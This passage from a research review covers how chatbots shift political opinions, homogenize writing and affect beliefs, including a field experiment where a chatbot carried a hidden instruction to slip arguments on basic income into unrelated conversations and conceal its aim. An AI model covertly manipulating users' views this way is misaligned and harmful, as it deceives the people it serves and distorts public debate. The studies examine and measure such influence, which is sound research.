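A chatbot can also influence a decision it helps someone make. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, complete two tasks with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Hidden text added to each message made some chatbots liberal and others conservative, and the rest had no planted bias.

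In the first task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most treated the chatbot like a search engine, and only about 6% asked for its opinion. The chatbot's slant still affected their views. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive of conservative causes than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive of those causes.

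In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
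| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved more than 8% of the budget toward the chatbot's priorities. Four of the eight changes, including both for education, differed reliably from those people made with the neutral chatbot.

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This fits the idea that emphasis matters, but nearly half the participants asked the chatbot how it would divide the money, so some of them may simply have taken its advice.

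### Leanings that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately introduced the bias in both autocomplete studies, the search summaries, Fisher and colleagues' two partisan chatbots and the prompted history summaries. These experiments show what effects a biased tool could have, but they don't measure the effects of autocomplete in an ordinary email program. The default history summaries are evidence of a model's own leaning. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot may also have had a leaning, because it made members of both parties more favourable to liberal causes such as multifamily housing. But every participant talked with a chatbot, so the shift could instead have come from learning about an unfamiliar topic.

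AI writing assistance can make people seem more extreme and confident in their political views, whether or not the model favours the left or the right. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited 23% of these versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. When readers who didn't know about the AI saw its versions, they rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The experiment did not test whether the writers' own views became more extreme.

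The distortion did affect other people, though. In a follow-up with 7,996 new readers, the AI versions moved opinions 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for the AI versions that most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero for those that changed it least.

Models can also reduce slant. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries that the AI tools in three web browsers wrote of American news articles. Another model labelled the slant of each article and summary. About 31% of the slanted articles received less slanted summaries, while nearly 95% of the neutral articles received neutral ones. Perhaps a model adds less slant when a journalist has already chosen the facts than when it writes a history from scratch. The tools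 also differ in age and design from GPT-4o, which Shu and colleagues used in their experiment.

The browsers treated the two parties differently, neutralizing 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. Hostile articles outnumbered favourable ones by about five to one in the sample. At these rates, the ratio in the summaries would be between six and seven to one, ignoring neutral articles that gained a slant, although fewer summaries than articles would take a side. Xia and colleagues suggest that the original articles may express the two attitudes differently, which could make one easier to remove. They did not measure the effect on readers.

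### Why warnings failed

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift in participants' opinions. When Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than before. About half the people who used Fisher and colleagues' biased chatbots recognized the bias. It seemed to influence them as much as it influenced the others, but the groups were too small to be sure.

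Yet some warnings weaken the effect of a chatbot that openly argues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The partisan warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested reduced persuasion by about a quarter.

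One likely reason for the difference is that a debate gives people someone to argue with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants argued back more once they knew the chatbot's purpose. With autocomplete, the slanted argument becomes part of the writer's own essay, so rejecting it means rejecting something they have just said. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed also felt in control because they could refuse or change any suggestion, so people who are warned to be careful may think they already are.

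The content of the warning probably matters too. Participants learned nothing new from the "AI-generated" label, since at least 98% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Those who saw the full instructions learned which way the chatbot would push. Naaman says the writers were warned to be careful because the AI was biased. A writer who then reads suggestions that seem balanced may not know what to correct for.

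The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If each group had 270 people and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 1 point, the experiment could reliably detect only reductions of about 0.24 points or more, roughly half the shift. It would probably have detected a benefit as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but could easily have missed one the size of DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

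Williams-Ceci now wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the suggestions while people write. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner on the screen throughout the conversation, but it had no effect when it only labeled the content as AI-generated. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, a precaution that none of these experiments tested.

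## The field experiment: eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

In the experiments on writing and summaries, the researchers chose the task. To study what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes, Velez and colleagues built one and followed its users through the summer of 2026. The chatbot inserted arguments about one policy into conversations on other subjects without telling the user. At the end of the study, some people who had used an unmodified version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy. The experiment measures both covert and overt persuasion on one issue, with the same questions and people from the same pool.

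### Building a chatbot that people would use

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could add a document describing their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Survey experiments don't give participants this time to get used to the chatbot, although people may give more weight to one they know.

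In early August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one overtly persuasive conversation during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

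The issue was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues expected people's views on it to be easy to influence. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that has studied it.

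The hidden instruction told the model to argue against the view each participant had expressed earlier, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was neutral. When a conversation touched on a related subject, the model was to explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked whether software would replace bookkeepers might get advice on retraining, followed by a remark that a guaranteed income would make the change easier. A second model checked these remarks, and if one in the closing paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

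The researchers expected the chatbot to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of the chatbot's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money and the economy to its home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group, in about 3.4% of their conversations. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

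### What changed

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The researchers compared the covert group with everyone who had used the unmodified chatbot, then gave one group the overt conversation and asked the questions again.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Range compatible with the data (95% confidence) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
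| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Range compatible with the data (95% confidence) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The evidence that covert persuasion had any effect is moderate, because chance alone would produce a shift this large in the intended direction about one time in 40. The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger. Weekly surveys, which included only one of the three questions, never detected a shift and showed no clear sign of one building.

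The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference. Participants answered minutes after the overt conversation, while many in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. In the survey experiments with follow-ups, between a third and just under 60% of the effect remained after about a month. At those rates, the overt effect of 0.36 SD would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.21 SD, still roughly four to six times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of either effect lasted.

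### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

To separate receiving the message from accepting it, the researchers counted conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it had been assigned, a stricter test than mentioning the policy. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed views only through those conversations, then

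effect on people reached = effect on the whole group / share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If these people had moved as much as those in the overt conversation, the whole covert group would have shifted by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times what the researchers found. The tenfold gap therefore arises because the covert persuasion reached only about half the group and moved the people it reached roughly a fifth as much as the overt conversation did.

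The covert arguments were short, which probably explains much of the second factor. When the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who saw the assigned argument at all saw it in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they read roughly 150 words in eight weeks. Users also have little reason to reply to a passing remark, and the remarks against basic income often began by conceding its benefits.

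The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group's attitudes had shifted by 0.099 SD, or 0.14 after the adjustment for exposure. Among those who had done so in the week before the survey, the shift was 0.059. People who discuss money the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

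Hiding the aim does not seem to have been the problem. In a July pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and had nearly disappeared by the final survey. The pilot's topic and comparison group differed from the main experiment's, but the results suggest that a chatbot with a concealed position can persuade people if they discuss the subject with it at length.

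Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who gave the chatbot more openings were more persuaded. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction and recorded how often the model would have raised the policy. The top third of participants by predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but attitudes shifted no more in the top third than in the bottom third.

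This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. One extra conversation would therefore add too little for the experiment to detect. The comparison makes it very unlikely that each additional remark had nearly as much effect as an overt conversation, but repetition may still produce a small, steady gain.

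### What the users noticed

Covert persuasion slightly worsened users' opinion of the chatbot, a drawback for its operator. On five-point scales, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased than the control group did and agreed 0.13 points more strongly that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it (0.13 points) or keep using it (0.14 points). These differences are small and were barely statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

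The covert group did not trust the chatbot less or send detectably fewer messages. But the weekly payment gave everyone a reason to stay, so the experiment can't show how many dissatisfied users would have left a commercial product.

A company could argue more openly, but people would notice. Participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The overt chatbot scored 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one, and the covert chatbot scored 0.13 SD higher. The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the covert one and twelve times as noticeable. Noticing did not protect people from being persuaded, but it matters because users who notice can complain or switch to a competitor, and journalists and regulators may hear about it.

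Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly, because the argument has to appear in its answers. An auditor would need to send many prompts or guess the subject to catch an instruction that surfaces in 3.4% of conversations.

### What it costs to get a voter talking

Unlike a chatbot's owner, who already has users but needs an opening to raise a political subject, a campaign can choose the subject but has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues centred their framework on this problem and tried to estimate the cost of reaching voters this way. They recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They divided the cost per person by the assumed effect to get the cost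 per persuaded voter. For a chatbot, they used the increase of about 5 percentage points that remained five weeks after their first experiment.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
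| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The journal version gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The chatbot's cost advantage depends on assuming that the video ad keeps only 1% of its effect outside a survey experiment, while the chatbot keeps all of it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect would remain in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. At 14%, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between roughly $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and the field experiment gives more reason to doubt that conversations people are paid to have are as persuasive in everyday use.

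Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad with the $1 reward sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, and reaching everyone on Prolific in the United States would yield 5,500.

This reluctance may explain a puzzle described in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, leading models changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable influence outside studies. This absence is weaker evidence against covert steering by a chatbot's owner, which outsiders could easily miss, than against influence by campaigns, which have to recruit people in public. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, predicts that lasting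 changes in public opinion will be rare because most people will keep consuming little political news.

### Could a determined company do better?

Several features of the field experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking, the researchers added prompts about the economy, and the issue gets little political attention, so opinions on it should be easier to change. Economic problems also came up relatively often, in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A chatbot instructed to change minds about abortion would have had about one opportunity for every 45 on the economy, and its users would probably have been surer of their views.

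Other features may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the models had no special training in persuasion. Such training made some models up to 51% more persuasive in the large survey experiments, though a gain of that size would raise the covert effect only to about 0.05 SD. A company could also feed its chatbot slanted sources or slant its answers to users' political questions, which this experiment did not test. People who have relied on a product for years may also trust it more than one they have used for a month.

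Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested short warnings before conversations with a persuasive chatbot and found that the warnings offer some protection. The notice in the field experiment could have had a similar effect, but it can't explain much of the gap, since people in the overt group received the same notice and still moved by 0.36 SD.

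The sample was not typical either. About half the participants were registered Democrats and a sixth were Republicans, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Politically engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

Even a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote. In the experiment, the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone the same way. If 44% of voters used its chatbot and their support shifted by 1 point, the overall result would shift by 0.44 points. This calculation assumes the central estimate is correct, but the true effect on the yes-or-no question could be zero.

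### Other trials lasting days or weeks

The field experiment can't show whether years of use would make a chatbot more persuasive. Morrin and colleagues theorize that memory and a steady persona will lead users to give a chatbot's claims more weight. In the experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

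Longer trials on other subjects offer limited support for the theory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either summaries of earlier conversations, a profile of the user based on a survey, or no information about the user. People's sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use. Personalization had less effect on these perceptions, but it did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

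*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot every weekday about either personal matters or policy debates. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. A single conversation may therefore exaggerate how appealing a friendly chatbot will remain. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations did not affect its appeal. Warmth slightly increased people's reliance on the chatbot, which included acting on its advice, by 2.7 points.

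People's preferences can also change through conversations they didn't choose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 participants talked with ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Another paper from the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that the conversations shifted preferences about emotional support even among people who had not chosen to have these conversations. A preference for confiding in a chatbot could affect whose political opinions a person hears.

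The closest comparison for political views is a social media experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, more than three times the covert chatbot's effect. The switch did not detectably change which party they supported.

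X's algorithm can show users political posts whenever they open the app, while the chatbot could add a political remark only when a user asked a suitable question. The algorithm also changed what users saw later, because those who switched to it began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect because people kept following those accounts. A remark about basic income at the end of a chatbot's answer didn't give users any accounts to follow.

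## Text studies: whether people's language and ideas are converging

A chatbot could also change a culture without arguing for anything. If hundreds of millions of people let a few similar models draft their emails, essays and posts, their writing may become more alike, and perhaps their speech and thinking too. Researchers call this homogenization and study it by comparing texts that people wrote with and without AI, or texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

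Wording and ideas can converge separately. Two people can argue opposite sides of rent control in similar prose, or make the same argument in very different words. There is fairly good evidence that wording is converging, but the evidence about ideas is weaker. This is partly because many studies compare texts by their embeddings, the kind of number lists that Cen and colleagues used to track chatbots' answers. Two texts can score as similar because they share a point, a topic or just a style.

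### The averaging model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out how far styles would converge under simple assumptions. Each writer has a preferred style and repeatedly uses a model that has its own. In the long run, the writer settles at

style = (1 − *c*) × preferred style + *c* × model's style,

where *c* is the pull of conformity, from 0 to 1. The paper treats a style as the frequencies of many features, such as particular words and sentence structures, but a single number is enough to show the idea. Say that 0 is very blunt and 10 is very formal, that one writer prefers each extreme, and that the model writes at 5. If *c* is 0.2, each writer moves a fifth of the way to the model, and they end at 1 and 9. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8 and stays there, because each writer's preference keeps pulling back.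 Two writers with no preference of their own, who moved a fifth of the remaining way in every round, would be only about 1 point apart after ten rounds.

The result also depends on whether the writers share a model and whether it learns from them. These are the outcomes for the same two writers, with *c* still at 0.2:

| Model | Writers end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, fixed at 5 | 1 and 9 | 8 |
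| Shared, fixed at 8 | 1.6 and 9.6 | 8 |
| Shared, learns equally from both writers | 1 and 9 | 8 |
| Personal, learns half from its own user and half from everyone | 0.6 and 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Personal, learns only from its own user | 0 and 10 | 10 |

A shared model that learns from its users changes where they settle but not how far apart they are. This is surprising because models that learn from AI-influenced text might be expected to narrow the language further each time. The result holds only if everyone conforms equally and has preferences that never change. The second assumption may fail for someone who learns to write with a chatbot at age ten, because they may have no earlier style to return to.

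Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming makes a text easier to read and more likely to please a reviewer, but the writer loses some authenticity and other writers lose some of their distinctiveness. Because writers ignore the loss to others, they conform too much. If they give legibility a weight of 2, authenticity 4 and distinctiveness 1, each moves a fifth of the way to the model, although all of them would be better off if nobody moved. If nobody cares about being distinctive, convergence is just useful standardization. The paper has no data from real writers, so it can't show how much they care about distinctiveness.

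### Why models give similar answers

Models can homogenize people's language and ideas only if they offer different people much the same thing. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) lists several studies in which models gave less varied answers after post-training than before. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training mostly brings out a sameness that pre-training has already created.

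The researchers gave four open models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, at successive stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same request already read like paraphrases of one another. Later stages made them only slightly more alike.

To test whether fine-tuning had caused the sameness, the researchers trained a raw Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none concerned the five test topics, which included time and doubt. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. Adding a single example of a favoured comparison raised that comparison's share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted that comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of the example. Fortier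 and colleagues also got raw models to converge through prompting alone.

The two accounts are compatible. Pre-training seems to supply the favourite answer, and post-training makes the model give it more reliably, much as it can amplify an imbalance in political opinions. The detailed evidence covers only metaphors in one small model. If the pattern holds more widely, adding some variety to the post-training examples won't be enough to make answers diverse.

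### Suggestions that pull Indian writers toward American style

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to either write unaided or see suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

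The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided texts, but only 83.5% of those written with suggestions. For the emails, which gave writers no reason to mention foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Grammar corrections don't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

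Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect comes from everyone drawing on the same source. Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unaided writers from the other to find out who was moving toward whom. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 SD, and Americans' writing closer to that of unaided Indians by 0.12 SD. These figures are less certain than they look, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations when only 118 people wrote them.

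The assisted texts lost some cultural detail. One unaided writer described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi with family. An assisted writer mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also filled the text with gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". There is much less evidence that people chose different topics. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 assisted Indians picked sushi, compared with none of the 24 unaided Indians, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

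### What AI revision changes

Earlier experiments found that autocomplete can shift a writer's own attitudes. AI revision can change what an essay argues even if its author's opinion stays the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text.

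That comparison is not randomized, because the 55 people chose how much to use the chatbot. About half wrote most of the essay themselves. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be the most willing to let a chatbot write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

The same paper has better evidence from 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models to compare human and AI revisions of the same text. The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to edit as little as possible.

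In one draft, the student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. This is only one example, and the overall comparison relies on embeddings, which may partly reflect changes in style rather than meaning. Outside a study, the writer could also reject the revision.

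Abdulhai and colleagues then looked at a machine-learning conference where, according to an outside analysis, AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who used AI this way may have been more lenient even without it.

When language models polish a message, they often preserve its topic but remove much of its tone. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this on messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. In one example, "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. After a small Llama model had polished the messages, a classifier kept 98% of its ability to identify their topics but only 42% of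 its ability to rank them by toxicity. Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of the loss, because messages that had differed in hostility were now nearly the same. Another model, which changed far fewer words, preserved almost all of the tone.

### Published text and speech

Researchers also look for the same changes outside experiments, in large collections of text. Chen and Chen cite Sourati and colleagues (2026), who found that writing varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. Chen and Chen also cite estimates that, by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases. Thejaswi and colleagues cite studies in which words typical of language models became more common in scientific papers and academic presentations.

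When a word that chatbots favor becomes more common in papers, the reason may be that models wrote some of the sentences. Speech is better evidence that people have picked up the words themselves. Yakura and colleagues (2024), cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that people are beginning to use chatbot-like language when they talk. But a speaker may be reading from notes that a chatbot drafted, so unscripted conversation would be better evidence still. Words also come into fashion for other reasons, and counting them can't show whether anyone's ideas have changed.

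### Code that looks alike but works differently

Expression is easier to separate from ideas in computer code, where two programs can use the same method under different variable names. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change in topic can't explain why their programs become more alike.

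Programs increasingly use the same "random seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Its value rarely matters, and many programmers pick 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026.

Burtch then measured similarity by comparing the literal text of the programs and, separately, by using embeddings designed to capture what code does. In a test with made-up programs, the first method grouped those with the same naming style, and the second grouped those with the same approach. After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest became more alike in their text, but Burtch found no significant change in approach. The convergence was mostly in variable names, data loading and plotting, and not in the choice of machine-learning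 algorithm. Contestants who had joined before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so the arrival of newcomers can't explain it.

The absence of a significant change in approach doesn't rule out a fall as large as the one in text. Average distance in text fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, and the data on approach are compatible with a fall of up to 0.0021. A second measure, the number of independent ways the programs in a contest differ, gives better evidence that the two changed differently. It fell clearly for text, and the data rule out an equally large fall for approach. However, approaches were a little more alike in contests where more of the programs' comments looked AI-written, which suggests a slight narrowing of ideas. This link was about half as strong as it was for text.

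Burtch suggests that people's work becomes more alike in the parts they let the model decide. A Kaggle contestant who asks for a particular algorithm may not care what the variables are called. This could also explain why essays seem to converge more than code, since someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness may let it choose the conclusion. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals missed, while a student or office worker may gain little from being original.

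### Reddit after ChatGPT's release

In the largest study of political text covered here, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that ChatGPT's release made the discussion more ideologically divided but less hostile. Metaxa and Engler also attribute these changes to the release. The study's design doesn't support the conclusion about division and only weakly supports the one about hostility.

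Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using phrases that each party favoured in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They classified authors by their average score from June through November 2021. Then they compared the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, to remove seasonal changes:

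effect = change after November 30, 2022 − change after November 30, 2021.

The effect was −0.0030 for liberal authors and +0.0026 for conservative ones, so the two groups seem to have moved apart, but splitting each effect into its two parts suggests a different interpretation.

| Authors | Change after November 30, 2021 | Change after November 30, 2022 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
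| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

The distance between the groups barely changed after ChatGPT came out. They had moved closer together a year earlier, and subtracting that earlier change makes them appear to have moved apart later.

The earlier movement probably results from how Wang and colleagues classified the commenters. At least half of all comments score exactly zero, so a few phrases can decide a commenter's classification. Someone who happened to mention gun violence twice in the autumn of 2021 may count as liberal, and that person's later comments will usually be closer to the middle. This effect, called regression to the mean, distorts the comparison year because Wang and colleagues used the autumn 2021 comments both to classify people and as the "before" period. They did not use the 2022 comments to classify anyone.

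Regression to the mean should be strongest for authors with few comments, whose averages are least reliable. The effect was about four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, but these authors' scores also changed by no more than 0.0002 after the release. A check with a false release date, one year too early, showed an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, when it should have shown none. Regression to the mean would predict this reversal. A fairer test would sort each year's authors by their comments from the preceding summer, so that any drift affected both years equally.

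Wang and colleagues also propose that AI-assisted replies increase division by agreeing with the posts they answer. They labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector rated least likely to be human-written, but people probably wrote most of these comments. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human-written, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT. Chen and Chen cite an estimate that under 3% of Reddit posts show signs of AI help.

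The fall in hostility doesn't have the sorting problem, and it did happen after November 2022. It is very small, at 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, and toxicity fell by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector rated as more human, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that polite AI comments had made the forum's users more polite. But the United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release and none the year before, so hostility may have fallen because the campaign had ended.

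## Truth: accuracy of beliefs and trust in chatbots as authorities

Studies of language can't show how chatbots affect people's grasp of the facts, because two people can write in nearly the same style and still disagree about whether an election was stolen. Three questions need separate answers: whether people's beliefs become more accurate when they use a chatbot, whether they defer to it by accepting what it says without checking the reasons, and whether their idea of what makes a claim true is changing. Experiments have produced good evidence on accuracy, less on deference and very little on the idea of truth.

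### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists assumed that facts would do little to change conspiracy believers' minds, because the theories seemed to meet an emotional or social need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier corrections may have failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. A chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. In their two experiments, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The effect was about as large two months later, whereas the effects of political conversations usually fade faster.

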